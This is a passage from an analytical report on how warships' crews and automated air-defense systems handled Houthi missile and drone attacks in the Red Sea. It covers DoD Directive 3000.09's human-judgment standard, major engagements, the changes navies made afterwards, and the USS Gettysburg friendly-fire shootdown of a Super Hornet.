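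The evidence that crews used automatic mode is stronger for Phalanx. Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the policy on autonomous weapons, gives the gun as an example of a weapon that a person switches to automatic, and adds that it had protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He comes close to saying that crews there used automatic mode, but he was explaining a policy and did not mention Gravely or any other ship. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, calls the gun automated and computer-controlled, but this is true of its design whatever mode it is in.

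Gravely's crew had so little time that the gun was probably in automatic, though an operator already watching the missile could have given the order to fire in a second or two. It isn't clear from the public record which happened, or whether any Aegis ship in the Red Sea ever fired a missile in Auto-Special.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the policy in force during the Red Sea campaign, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It revised a 2012 policy drafted by a working group under Scharre, who later analyzed the revision (Scharre, 2023).

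The standard does not define what is appropriate. Horowitz says the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop" because they wanted an informed human decision before the use of force, but not necessarily one for every target. In his Phalanx example, a commander authorizes the use of the gun, and an operator switches it to automatic. By that reasoning, a captain who activates a doctrine statement at 20:00 has exercised judgment over a shot fired at 02:10. How good that judgment was depends on how well the captain foresaw what would be flying then.

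The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Auto-Special fits that definition, as does Phalanx in automatic mode. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if they target objects rather than people, but the human judgment standard and the rules of engagement still apply to them.

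A cruise missile that the radar detects at 15 km is clearly time-critical, but a single slow drone 50 km away is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. Under the directive, regional commanders may not use these weapons outside the exceptions without specific approval, so on a strict reading a captain should not leave such a drone to Auto-Special. The exception also covers only "local defense". That includes ships defending each other over a network, but less clearly covers a destroyer protecting a tanker some distance away.

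The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so the human step that Montgomery describes comes from the Navy's own doctrine. Tan (2026) similarly observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons can run fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use. The Navy could therefore remove the human step without buying new equipment.

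Montgomery thinks policymakers rely too much on that step. The paper opens with an imagined attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after the alarm because its crew had set Aegis to wait for permission. Druggan's main concern was accountability. He said the captain answers for every weapon that leaves the ship, and "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap". The two positions can be reconciled to some extent, because a captain can be accountable for a rule as well as for an order, though it's harder to blame a captain for a rule that was sensible when it was set but wrong hours later.

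Washington began revising the policy in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the human judgment requirement. The directive evidently survived, because a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress worried the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline.

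Much of the 2026 dispute was about newer technology. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Aegis doctrine statements don't need such models. A new directive could still change how freely captains may use Auto-Special, but it would not affect how anyone judges the shots of 2023 to 2025, which came under the 2023 directive.

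### Iver Huitfeldt: missiles that would not fire

In March 2024, the radar and missile systems of the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt, which was supporting Prosperity Guardian, failed during a Houthi drone attack. For half an hour, the crew could not fire the ship's Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles. Up to half of the shells from its 76 mm guns burst too early and close to the ship, according to Newdick.

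Even a drone flying at 50 meters per second covers 90 km in half an hour, so one could have come over the horizon and reached the frigate before the missiles worked again. No public record shows that anything hit the ship.

Switching to manual doesn't fix this kind of failure. A person can decide to fire, but still needs the radar to track the target and the computer to pass its position to the missile. Guns depend on automation too, because an anti-aircraft shell typically carries a fuze that sets it off near the target, and nobody can override the fuze once the shell is in the air. If half the shells burst early, the crew has to fire twice as many to get the same number near the drone, and some of the fragments may come back toward the ship.

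Denmark's chief of defense, General Flemming Lentfer, lost his post over the incident and an alleged cover-up, and the frigate went home. The Danish news site Olfi, which Newdick cites, reported that the navy had sent the ship into a hostile area with a faulty radar and defective ammunition. If so, the navy could have found the faults before the ship sailed, but probably only through live firing. The test that American crews run with the key at red, which prevents firing, can reveal a rule that would fire at the wrong thing, but not a missile that won't launch or a shell that bursts too soon.

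## How ships fought the heaviest attacks, and what they changed afterwards

Most Houthi attacks involved one or two weapons, so a crew whose radar and missiles were working could usually deal with each weapon before the next arrived. A few attacks were much larger, and they are the best public evidence of how many times a watch team can decide to fire in one night. Navies have published only outlines of these attacks, giving the number of objects shot down, the ships that took part and sometimes the weapons used. No public account lists the shots in order or names the person who authorized each one.

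### USS Carney, 19 October 2023

Carney had entered the Fifth Fleet's waters only the day before, Altman (2024) reports in *USS Carney Destroyed 65 Houthi Targets During Its Cruise*. At about 4 p.m. someone ordered sailors over the loudspeakers to clear the weather decks, the open parts of the ship. Justin Parker, a radar technician in the sleeping quarters, had never heard that order before and knew of no drill planned for that day. Immediately after the order, he heard missiles leaving the ship and the 5-inch gun firing, according to the U.S. Navy.

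The Navy's total of 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles is a later figure. In March 2024, Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) still reported three cruise missiles. Analysts may have found the fourth in the ship's data, but the Navy has not explained the change. A Navy photograph shows the crew firing an SM-2 that day. Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024) says Carney shot down drones with SM-3s, which must be a mistake, because the SM-3 hits targets above the atmosphere.

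Another photograph, described in Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*, shows Commander Robertson, the captain, in the combat information center during the fight, so he could have ordered shots himself. The Navy hasn't said whether he did or whether a tactical action officer fired on his behalf, and both may well have happened over the ten hours.

Even the length of the fight is uncertain. The Navy calls it a ten-hour standoff, but a Navy spokesman quoted in *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* described a "three-hour interception engagement". Perhaps the crew did nearly all its firing in three hours and stayed on alert for ten.

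### The Red Sea, 9 January 2024

The crews were already expecting this large drone attack when Lieutenant Freddy Hamblin, an officer on the bridge of HMS Diamond, came on watch after sunset, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond returns to Portsmouth after historic front-line mission* (2024). Hamblin didn't say why they expected it.

At about 9:15 p.m. Yemen time, the Houthis launched drones, cruise missiles and a ballistic missile toward shipping lanes where dozens of merchant vessels were sailing. CENTCOM announced that four destroyers (the American Gravely, Laboon and Mason, and the British Diamond) and F/A-18s from the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower shot down 21 of the drones and missiles. It did not say which ships or aircraft shot down which weapons.

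Diamond's part is clearer. According to the BBC, its crew destroyed seven drones: six with Sea Viper, the British system that fires Aster missiles, and one with a 30 mm gun. Erin Graham, the ship's electronic warfare director, described a "big swarm attack" that escalated very quickly.

In Forces News' *Drone-killer HMS Diamond tweaked tactics to down waves of Houthi attacks*, Commander Evans, the ship's captain, said that the radar detects an object and passes the track to the command system, and the air warfare officers and their team then choose which target to engage. Forces News notes, in a description of photographs from that night, that the captain would also have been in the operations room. Evans did not say whether he approved each shot or had told his officers to fire as they saw fit.

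The gun shot depended most on one person, Able Seaman Winton. A drone was passing down Diamond's side toward a merchant ship, and Winton picked it out in the dark while Diamond pitched and moved at high speed. Forces News' *Sailor who saved lives after shooting down Houthi drone with 30mm cannon* describes the gun as aimed by hand without targeting technology. The BBC says a sailor operated it remotely from the operations room. Both accounts could be true if Winton steered the gun by hand while watching a camera image.

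Diamond's navigator said the destroyers were maneuvering at high speed close to merchant ships and to each other. A crew in that position has to identify the target and check what is behind it, especially before firing a gun.

Evans also said that "30 or 40" drones were in the air, about twice the 18 that the ships and jets shot down. The rest may have crashed or flown past, or some may have been false or duplicate tracks. If Evans was right, the watch had to assess far more objects than it fired at, so the number of shootdowns understates its work.

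### Alsace, 21 March 2024

Newdick reports that Jérôme Henry, captain of the French frigate Alsace, told Le Figaro his crew had responded to drones at least half a dozen times and to three ballistic missile attacks during a 71-day mission. On the morning of 21 March, the Alsace was escorting civilian ships in the southern Red Sea when the Houthis launched three anti-ship ballistic missiles from Yemen. The crew shot down all three with Aster 30 missiles, according to Militarnyi's *French Alsace frigate intercepts three ballistic missiles in the Red Sea*.

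Naval News' *French Navy Air Defense FREMM Intercepts 3 Ballistic Missiles* (2024) concluded from an image released by the French military that Alsace had fired a salvo of three interceptors. If the ship fired only those, each had to hit to stop all three missiles, but the crew may have fired more that the image doesn't show.

The French have not said how far apart the missiles arrived. In the earlier illustration, a crew with two minutes' warning had about 18 seconds to decide whether to fire on one missile. If three arrive together, the officer has the same 18 seconds for all of them, so the practical choice is to authorize one salvo against the group. This shortcut is reasonable for ballistic missiles, because the reasons for shooting at one usually apply to the others. It would be riskier with a group of drones, since one of the tracks could be a friendly aircraft.

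Slaars, the French commander for the region, had operational command of the frigate, but he could hardly have approved the shots in the time available, so Henry or one of the ship's officers almost certainly approved them.

### Stockdale and Spruance, autumn 2024

In November 2024 the Houthis attacked the destroyer USS Stockdale as it passed through Bab el-Mandeb toward the Gulf of Aden. Vice Admiral Cooper said at a conference two months later that, in the six to nine hours before the ship entered the dangerous area, the crew exchanged data with analysts in San Diego and changed the ship's radar settings and tactics at least three times (Defense One, *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat*, 2025).

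Cooper did not list what the Houthis fired or who gave the orders. Stockdale's crew reportedly also used the 5-inch gun that autumn to shoot down a drone they had detected late. The gun suits that situation because a drone 6 km away, flying at 50 meters per second, is two minutes from impact, which is enough time for a gun crew to fire, watch the result and fire again.

A sister ship, USS Spruance, shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three anti-ship cruise missiles and seven attack drones in one fight. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, gave these numbers in January 2025, as Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea*. He gave no date for the fight, but Spruance came home in December, so this could have been the attack on Stockdale.

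Spruance faced 13 targets, fewer than Carney's 19, but they were probably harder to defend against. Six were fast weapons designed to hit ships, and the crew had to switch between targets, with seconds to respond to some and minutes for others.

### How close together the targets came

| Action | Shot down | Period | Average gap | Who shared the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney, 19 October 2023 | 19 | 10 hours, or 3 | 32 minutes, or 9.5 | One destroyer |
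| 9 January 2024 | 21 | Unpublished | Unknown | Four destroyers and carrier jets |
| 22 February 2024 | 6 drones | 1 hour | 10 minutes | American aircraft and a coalition warship |
| Drone attack in March 2024 | 28 drones | Several hours | Unknown | American, British, French and Danish forces |
| Alsace, 21 March 2024 | 3 | Unpublished | Unknown | One frigate |
| Spruance, autumn 2024 | 13 | Unpublished | Unknown | Spruance, perhaps with others |

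The February figures are from CENTCOM's *Feb. 22 Red Sea Update* (2024), and those for the March drone attack are from Altman.

One target every half hour sounds manageable, and so does one every nine or ten minutes. But weapons don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose n weapons arrive at random moments over a period T. The chance that at least two of them come within a time d of each other is

1 − (1 − (n − 1)d/T)ⁿ

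If 19 weapons arrive over ten hours, the chance that at least two arrive within two minutes of each other is about 70%. Over three hours, the chance is about 99%. The Houthis could also deliberately launch several weapons together, which would make close arrivals even more likely.

The officer's workload also depends on how close together the drones arrive, which the average doesn't show. If each drone needs three minutes of the tactical action officer's attention, 19 drones need 57 minutes, less than a third of a three-hour fight. But if six of them arrive within five minutes, those six alone need 18 minutes of attention. The officer then has to approve shots at several tracks at once, delegate some of the decisions, or use a rule the captain set beforehand.

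Carney's whole deployment was uneven in the same way. The Navy says the ship destroyed 45 Houthi weapons. The crew shot down 19 of them on 19 October and 14, all drones, on 16 December. The other 12 were spread over the rest of the roughly six-month deployment.

### Why 51 engagements can mean 65 targets

When Carney came home, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, said the ship had fought 51 engagements. A Navy release credited the crew with 45 Houthi weapons destroyed, plus 20 targets on land in two strikes on Yemen. Altman adds the 45 and the 20 to get 65, but the crew was defending against something in flight only in the 45 cases, so 65 is the wrong measure of the load on the sailors on watch.

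That leaves six engagements, which the Navy hasn't explained. Altman assumes they were against Houthi weapons that the crew failed to destroy, but says it is unclear what happened. Some may have been misses, but the 51 may also include the two strikes, or shots at missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024.

Franchetti's figure seems to be based on roughly one engagement per target. If the 19 October fight were a single engagement and 16 December another, the remaining 12 weapons would have to account for 49 more engagements. *Danger for Sailors Grows* uses a different count. It mentions more than 40 destroyer engagements by the end of January 2024, in which five ships had shot down more than 50 drones and around 20 missiles, so one engagement clearly could include several targets. Dividing one of these totals by the other, or comparing two ships by "engagements", could therefore be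 badly misleading.

### Skill, luck and easier targets

Commander Eric Blomberg, the captain of USS Laboon, told the Associated Press that his side only had to get it wrong once, The Christian Science Monitor reported. By January 2025 Cooper had counted 170 Houthi attacks on American warships, none of which had hit. The anonymous former destroyer commander Ziezulewicz interviewed thought there was "a lot of luck involved".

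He could be right even if crews were very good. If each attack had a 1% chance of hitting, ships would still have an 18% chance of getting through 170 attacks without a hit. At 3% per attack, that chance falls below 1%. So the record makes a high failure rate unlikely, at least if the attacks were roughly alike and independent of one another. But it isn't enough to distinguish a nearly perfect defense from one that would eventually have let something through.

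Some attacks would also have missed anyway. None of the four ballistic missiles launched during the night the BBC spent aboard Diamond directly threatened the ship. If such launches count among the 170, the crews' record is weaker evidence of how well they could shoot.

Many of the weapons, especially early on, weren't aimed at warships. Those that Carney encountered in October were probably bound for Israel, and those of 9 January were flying toward merchant ships. Around the same time, Cooper told reporters there was no specific information that the Houthis had directly targeted any American ship. A year later, he counted 170 attacks on American warships and 140 on merchant ships. The Houthis probably did target warships more after the United States and Britain began bombing them, but an attack on a convoy can fall into either category, so part of the shift may reflect how attacks were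 classified.

Defending a merchant ship can be harder than self-defense because the destroyer may be far from the ship or on the wrong side of it. Warships have been much less successful at protecting merchant ships than at protecting themselves. On 22 February 2024, the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles into the Gulf of Aden and hit the cargo ship Islander. In early March, they fired five in two days. Carney shot one down, but two hit merchant ships, and three sailors died on the True Confidence. No public account shows whether a warship was close enough to stop the missiles that hit.

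Sharing targets between ships also made the biggest attacks easier to defend against. Diamond shot down a third of the 21 targets on 9 January. Even if the jets had hit nothing, the three American destroyers would have had an average of fewer than five each. But the ships had to agree on who would take which target, or two ships might have fired at the same drone while another drone got through.

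Bradley Martin, the retired officer, thought crews were mostly handling the engagements correctly. He based this on the number of engagements, which he said was far higher in one year than the Navy's total for the previous 50. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, made a similar case in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), pointing out that sailors were steaming among merchant ships at night, ready to fire at a moment's notice, month after month.

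The record better supports Martin and Pyle's view of how the crews handled the attacks they faced, but it is weaker evidence about the next attack, which is what worried the former commander. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, warned in June 2024 that the Houthis were close to mounting attacks the United States couldn't stop every time. According to the public record, they never mounted such an attack against an American warship, but they also never fired dozens of ballistic and cruise missiles at one ship at the same time.

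### What the navies changed

The Americans have said the most about what they changed after the attacks. But most of these accounts come from the officers responsible for the changes, who had reason to describe them as successes.

| Change | In use by | More time to decide? | Fewer decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-inch gun against drones | October 2023 | More before the first shot, less after it | No |
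| Jets intercepting drones ahead of the ships | January 2024, more often by June | Yes, if the pilot finds the drone first | Yes, but more friendly tracks to protect |
| Red Sea tactics in training | February 2024 | No, but crews may recognize threats faster | No |
| Radar advice from ashore | February 2024 | Yes, if it means earlier detection | Yes, if it removes false tracks |
| Aegis software updates | March 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
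| Data review within three days | August 2024 | Not during the attack itself | No |

#### Jets and guns instead of missiles

At first, American crews mostly used SM-2 and SM-6 missiles against drones. Fabey reports in *USN relies more on carrier air wing and non-kinetic operations* that by June 2024 the Navy was relying more on aircraft from the carrier Eisenhower and on non-kinetic methods, such as jamming, which disable a drone without hitting it. The carrier's captain, Chris Hill, said fighters flying ahead of the ships could deal with drones on their own. The air group also managed its fuel better so that more jets would be in the air when drones were, Fabey reports in *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats*.

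Part of the reason was cost, since members of Congress had complained about using expensive missiles on cheap drones. McLane said captains didn't worry about the price of a missile and shouldn't. But they do have to worry about running out. According to Task & Purpose, a destroyer like Carney can carry up to 90 anti-aircraft missiles, and American ships couldn't reload their launch cells at sea. At McLane's average of two rounds per incoming missile, 90 would be enough for 45 targets, and a ship that also carries Tomahawks has room for fewer anti-aircraft missiles. RUSI's *Lessons from the Black and Red Sea on the Use and Design* says the jets' intercepts were critical to keeping the ships from running out of missiles.

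McLane's other figures give an idea of how much of the work jets took over. In 15 months, American surface ships fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s, and 160 rounds from 5-inch guns. Navy ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 drones and missiles. Even if each of the 220 ship-launched missiles destroyed a different target, almost half the targets would be left for jets, helicopters, guns and jammers. If ships fired two missiles at each target, that share would be nearly three quarters. Some of the SM-3s were probably fired at Iranian missiles, which would raise the share slightly.

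When pilots shoot down drones far from the ship, the tactical action officer has fewer decisions to make about whether to fire. Somebody still has to authorize the pilots' shots, however, and some of the officer's remaining decisions are harder because the ship's watch has more friendly jets to keep track of.

Using a gun instead of a missile gives a crew more time to identify a drone but less time to react if the first shot misses. If a drone is approaching at 50 meters per second, a crew that waits to fire a gun at 5 km, instead of firing a missile at 20 km, gains five minutes to identify it. But if the gun misses, the drone is at most 100 seconds away. Pyle wanted crews to take the first shot at the longest possible range to give them "decision space", meaning time to react if it failed. Tom Karako, who was interviewing him, said that letting threats come closer to use something cheaper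 might require a different tolerance for risk. Pyle answered that the Navy wouldn't field a cheaper weapon if the added risk was unacceptable.

A gun is therefore a good choice against a lone drone that nobody is sure about, unless a cruise missile might appear during those 100 seconds.

#### Having experts ashore check the shots

After 19 October, the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops the Navy's surface tactics, set up a round-the-clock watch to help ships. As attacks slowed, it moved to weekly meetings with crews and commanders. According to Navy Times, each ship's crew sends a "storyboard" of what they think happened, along with the data from the ship's radars and combat system. Engineers and tactics instructors compare the two, then tell the crew about new Houthi behavior, better settings or changes to tactics.

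The comparison is useful because people misremember fights. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, recalled that when he was a young officer, his ship mailed its Aegis tapes ashore and waited months for an analysis. By then the crew generally couldn't remember what it had done.

The first Red Sea review took about 40 days, McLane said. Counted from 19 October, that ends on 28 November, one day before Carney's next engagement on the list that a defense official gave Altman. That might have been just fast enough then, but it would have been too slow once attacks came every few days. By August 2024 the Navy had cut the process from as much as 55 days to 72 hours, and by January 2025 to about 48 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that forces used the process for quick updates 55 times in 15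 months, or about once every eight days.

This feedback can correct a bad habit or setting before the next attack, though it doesn't give a watch more time during one. Pyle said some crews simply heard that their engagement had been "spot on". That could also help, since a crew that doubts a correct decision may hesitate the next time.

#### Tuning the radar

Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the development center, called the Red Sea one of the hardest places in the world for radar. Robertson said Aegis can perform differently in the morning and in the evening (Fabey, *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*). Carney's crew sent data ashore in real time, and specialists helped them adjust the system to the conditions.

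Ships about to deploy were already training with the center's tuning advice by mid-February 2024, according to C4ISRNET's *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024). Marks said crews also set their systems to look for what the Houthis had, such as objects within certain speed ranges, rather than for Chinese or Russian weapons.

This change is the most likely to give a crew more time, because it can reveal a drone farther out. But more sensitive settings usually let in more clutter, and a filter built around the usual Houthi speeds could delay detection of a new weapon that flies at a different speed. The Navy hasn't published its settings or any before-and-after ranges, so outsiders can't tell how well it balanced these risks.

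Cooper also praised Maven, software that combines data from many sensors into a single display, and said his command used it every day. According to Defense One, he was probably referring to the Pentagon's AI tool of that name. Cooper said it reached tactical units but gave no example of it affecting a ship's decision to fire.

#### New software during the campaign

By March 2024, five months after Carney's first fight, some destroyers in the region had new Aegis software for countering drones. The Abraham Lincoln carrier group tested changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Marks reported "a significant increase in capability" but would not say what the software did. The Navy could move this quickly because it already had a process for releasing small changes between major versions of Aegis.

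That year American warships also received their first over-the-air software updates in combat, which improved Aegis's performance against cruise and ballistic missiles, according to *Software-Defined Warships* (Sherbinin and Gray, 2025). Sherbinin was a serving Navy technology officer, and Gray had founded a company that builds uncrewed ships, so both had reasons to be enthusiastic. McLane said specialists sometimes still had to fly to the ship to make sure the software loaded correctly. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two senior Navy officials say the service now updates combat systems over the air on some ships.

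Software could give a crew more time by forming tracks sooner, leave it fewer decisions by labeling more tracks automatically, or only guide the interceptor better. These changes would affect human control very differently, and the public descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell them apart.

European changes are harder to trace. Evans said Diamond's crew amended some tactics and procedures for the new threat, but did not say which ones. According to RUSI, British destroyers lacked some of the data links that let Aegis ships make full use of what aircraft detect. American crews with those links can engage some targets beyond their own radar horizon, which could give them far more time to respond to a cruise missile than any adjustment to the ship's radar.

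#### Practicing the last attack

New crews could start with some of what earlier ones had learned. In Bahrain, sailors from USS Mason replayed their engagements for the crew of USS John S. McCain in a combat information center and explained how they had set up the system. Mason's captain later sent his combat systems officer to help train a carrier's crew. At the Navy's school for surface officers, students in simulators faced Red Sea clutter and drones that flew like Houthi ones, the Australian Naval Institute reports. By January 2025, instructors were getting data from deployed ships within hours or days, according to *Navy Leaders Say Faster Training Is Key Lesson Learned from Red Sea* (2025).

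Marks thought existing tactics were solid and needed only minor changes. If officers mostly decide by recognizing familiar situations, as the Navy's earlier research found, realistic practice should help them use ten seconds better. But crews could learn the last attack too well and be slow to recognize a different one. The Navy tried to limit this risk by regularly updating its "Red Sea Syllabus", the material that ships study before entering the area.

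Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, was more worried about dependence on the network. He told Defense One that a good captain knows high technology may fail when it is needed, and has already worked out how to maneuver the ship if a missile fails to launch. Public descriptions of the new training mention clutter, drones and missiles but not a failed radar or a lost link to San Diego, though crews may well practice for both.

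## How USS Gettysburg came to fire on two American jets

Early on 22 December 2024, much of the equipment that the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg used to recognize friendly aircraft was failing. The crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman for Houthi cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 at each. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other missile passed just behind the second jet.

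In its first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, US Central Command mentioned only the jet that went down. The Navy gave a fuller account in December 2025, when it released a heavily redacted 152-page report on the investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh.

### From the strikes to the first missile

Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier group, but it had been back in the Red Sea for only three days, and its crew had not helped plan that evening's strikes on Yemen. Investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) found that people across the watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. Marine Corps Times reports that the carrier's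 air wing had prepared an air-defense brief, but the group's air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

The strikes began at about 8 p.m. Yemen time (the investigators used Zulu, or universal, time, which is three hours behind). Link 16 went down at about 9 p.m. and came back just after midnight. The Houthis responded sooner than the group had expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones and had reports of more drones in the air, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

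Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The aircraft in the air no longer matched the plan, which his watch had not understood well even before the change.

Several problems coincided as the jets headed back to the carrier. A new watch was taking over Gettysburg's combat information center. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF system and the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the group's air surveillance plane, both malfunctioned. Some messages about the returning jets went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe every friendly aircraft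 had landed. The jets still in the air appeared on their screens as unknown tracks, and the crew concluded they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

### The shots and the missing cease-fire

At 2:25 a.m. the crew fired at the first jet, a Super Hornet that had been refueling other aircraft and was coming in to land. (Other accounts give times from shortly before 2 a.m. to about 3 a.m.) The two aviators saw the missile go up and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. The pilot later told investigators that they "had no options", and they ejected just before it hit.

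About a minute later, a second Super Hornet, which had recently refueled from the first, was approaching the carrier. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile turn toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and asked for "one more second" before ejecting. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it.

Accounts differ on why the missile missed. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated. If someone on Gettysburg did stop it, that person had realized the mistake within seconds. But an order to self-destruct would normally have blown the missile up in the air, and the aircrew saw it explode when it reached the water, so it may have run out of speed instead.

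Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The published accounts don't explain why.

The strike group's lawyer was the first person outside the cruiser to notice the mistake, seeing friendly "blue tracks" where there was supposed to be a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the group's admiral, had received the first report of an engagement at 2:25 but for almost five minutes did not cancel it or order anyone to hold or cease fire.

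A cease-fire order at any point in those five minutes would have come too late for the first jet. To prevent the shot at the second, it would have had to reach Gettysburg within about a minute. Investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped that second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That was possible, since the order takes only a few words, but someone would have had to believe the radio call immediately. An order in the remaining four minutes would mainly have protected the third jet and anything else still flying.

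An order might not have been enough, either. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

### Who authorized the shots, and in which mode

Investigators said the captain made the decision to engage. Business Insider quotes them as saying that "the decisions to shoot were wrong", with the plural referring to both missiles. No published account covers how he gave the orders, what the tactical action officer advised, or who pressed the button.

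They don't name the Aegis setting either, but it was probably not Auto-Special, in which the computer fires by itself. Investigators faulted the captain for having "low situational awareness" and said his team could not help him regain it. They seem to describe someone deciding as the tracks came in. The ship didn't fire at the third jet, which also suggests that a person was deciding. Under an automatic rule, the computer would probably have fired at that jet too, unless the jet failed to meet one of the criteria or somebody turned the key to stop it. Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM all fit the evidence, because each requires a person to act before the missile launches.

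The orders in force may have made it easier to fire. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the group was under its highest air warning, which meant the defending ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". If so, the captain could fire on a track without evidence that it was a missile, as long as nothing showed it was a friendly jet. The crew of the German frigate Hessen had followed a similar procedure when they fired at an American drone ten months earlier.

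### Why the jets looked like missiles

The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the first shot, so it can't be the whole explanation. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other units. Link 16 had been performing poorly for weeks and had dropped out many times in the days and hours before the shooting.

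The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was worse. Watchstanders described replies that were out of date or missing from the display, and tracks that moved in spirals. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

The crew could have allowed for these faults if everyone had known about them. But people on the ship did not properly report them up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about the IFF failures. The watchstanders who had just taken over did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The fault therefore did more harm than it would have an hour earlier, when some of the people on watch may have known not to trust the display.

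Eyer suggested that software faults may explain the missing replies. He was writing in early 2025, months before the Navy released its investigation, and relied on unnamed people who each knew part of the story, so his details are less certain than the investigators' findings. According to him, the faults sometimes left IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar signals stuck in Gettysburg's command computer. He wrote that the Navy's engineers had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults. Officials later confirmed part of this, telling reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to Gettysburg and that the Navy had found risky errors in Aegis software on a number of ships.

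The helicopter landing may also have caused the crew to lose a correct identification of the jet. Eyer wrote that at least one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from it before the landing. The crew then shut down a large part of the radar to protect the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labeled it a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. This would be an easy mistake to make, because a jet that is already close when the radar comes back on appears suddenly, as a low-flying missile does when it comes over the horizon.

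The jet's speed should have made the crew doubt that it was a missile, since a jet in a carrier's landing pattern typically flies at less than half the speed of a Houthi cruise missile. The published accounts do not give the speed or height of either track, but The Washington Times quotes a finding that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the tracks were friendly.

#### The belief that everyone had landed

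The crew's mistake about which aircraft were still flying may have mattered more than any broken system. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the watch thinks there is only a 1% chance that a friendly jet is still flying, so an unidentified track is 99 times as likely to be hostile as friendly. If the watch also assumes the 5% IFF failure rate from the Hessen example, the lack of an IFF reply raises the odds that the track is hostile to 1,980 to 1, a probability of 99.95%.

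Now suppose friendly jets are still returning, so the track is as likely to be a jet as a missile, and the faulty IFF system misses half of the replies. The same silence then raises the odds of a missile only to 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the crew is about to fire on a friendly jet.

Even with IFF working perfectly, the watch would have started at 99%, already above the 98% threshold in the earlier example about airliners. Somebody who believes that all the jets have landed might therefore fire without any information from IFF. The most useful correction would have been a reliable count of the aircraft still in the air.

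The captain had some reason to doubt the count, since he knew that commanders had changed the jets' tasks. It isn't public whether he connected that change with the count.

### Seven days out of forty-five

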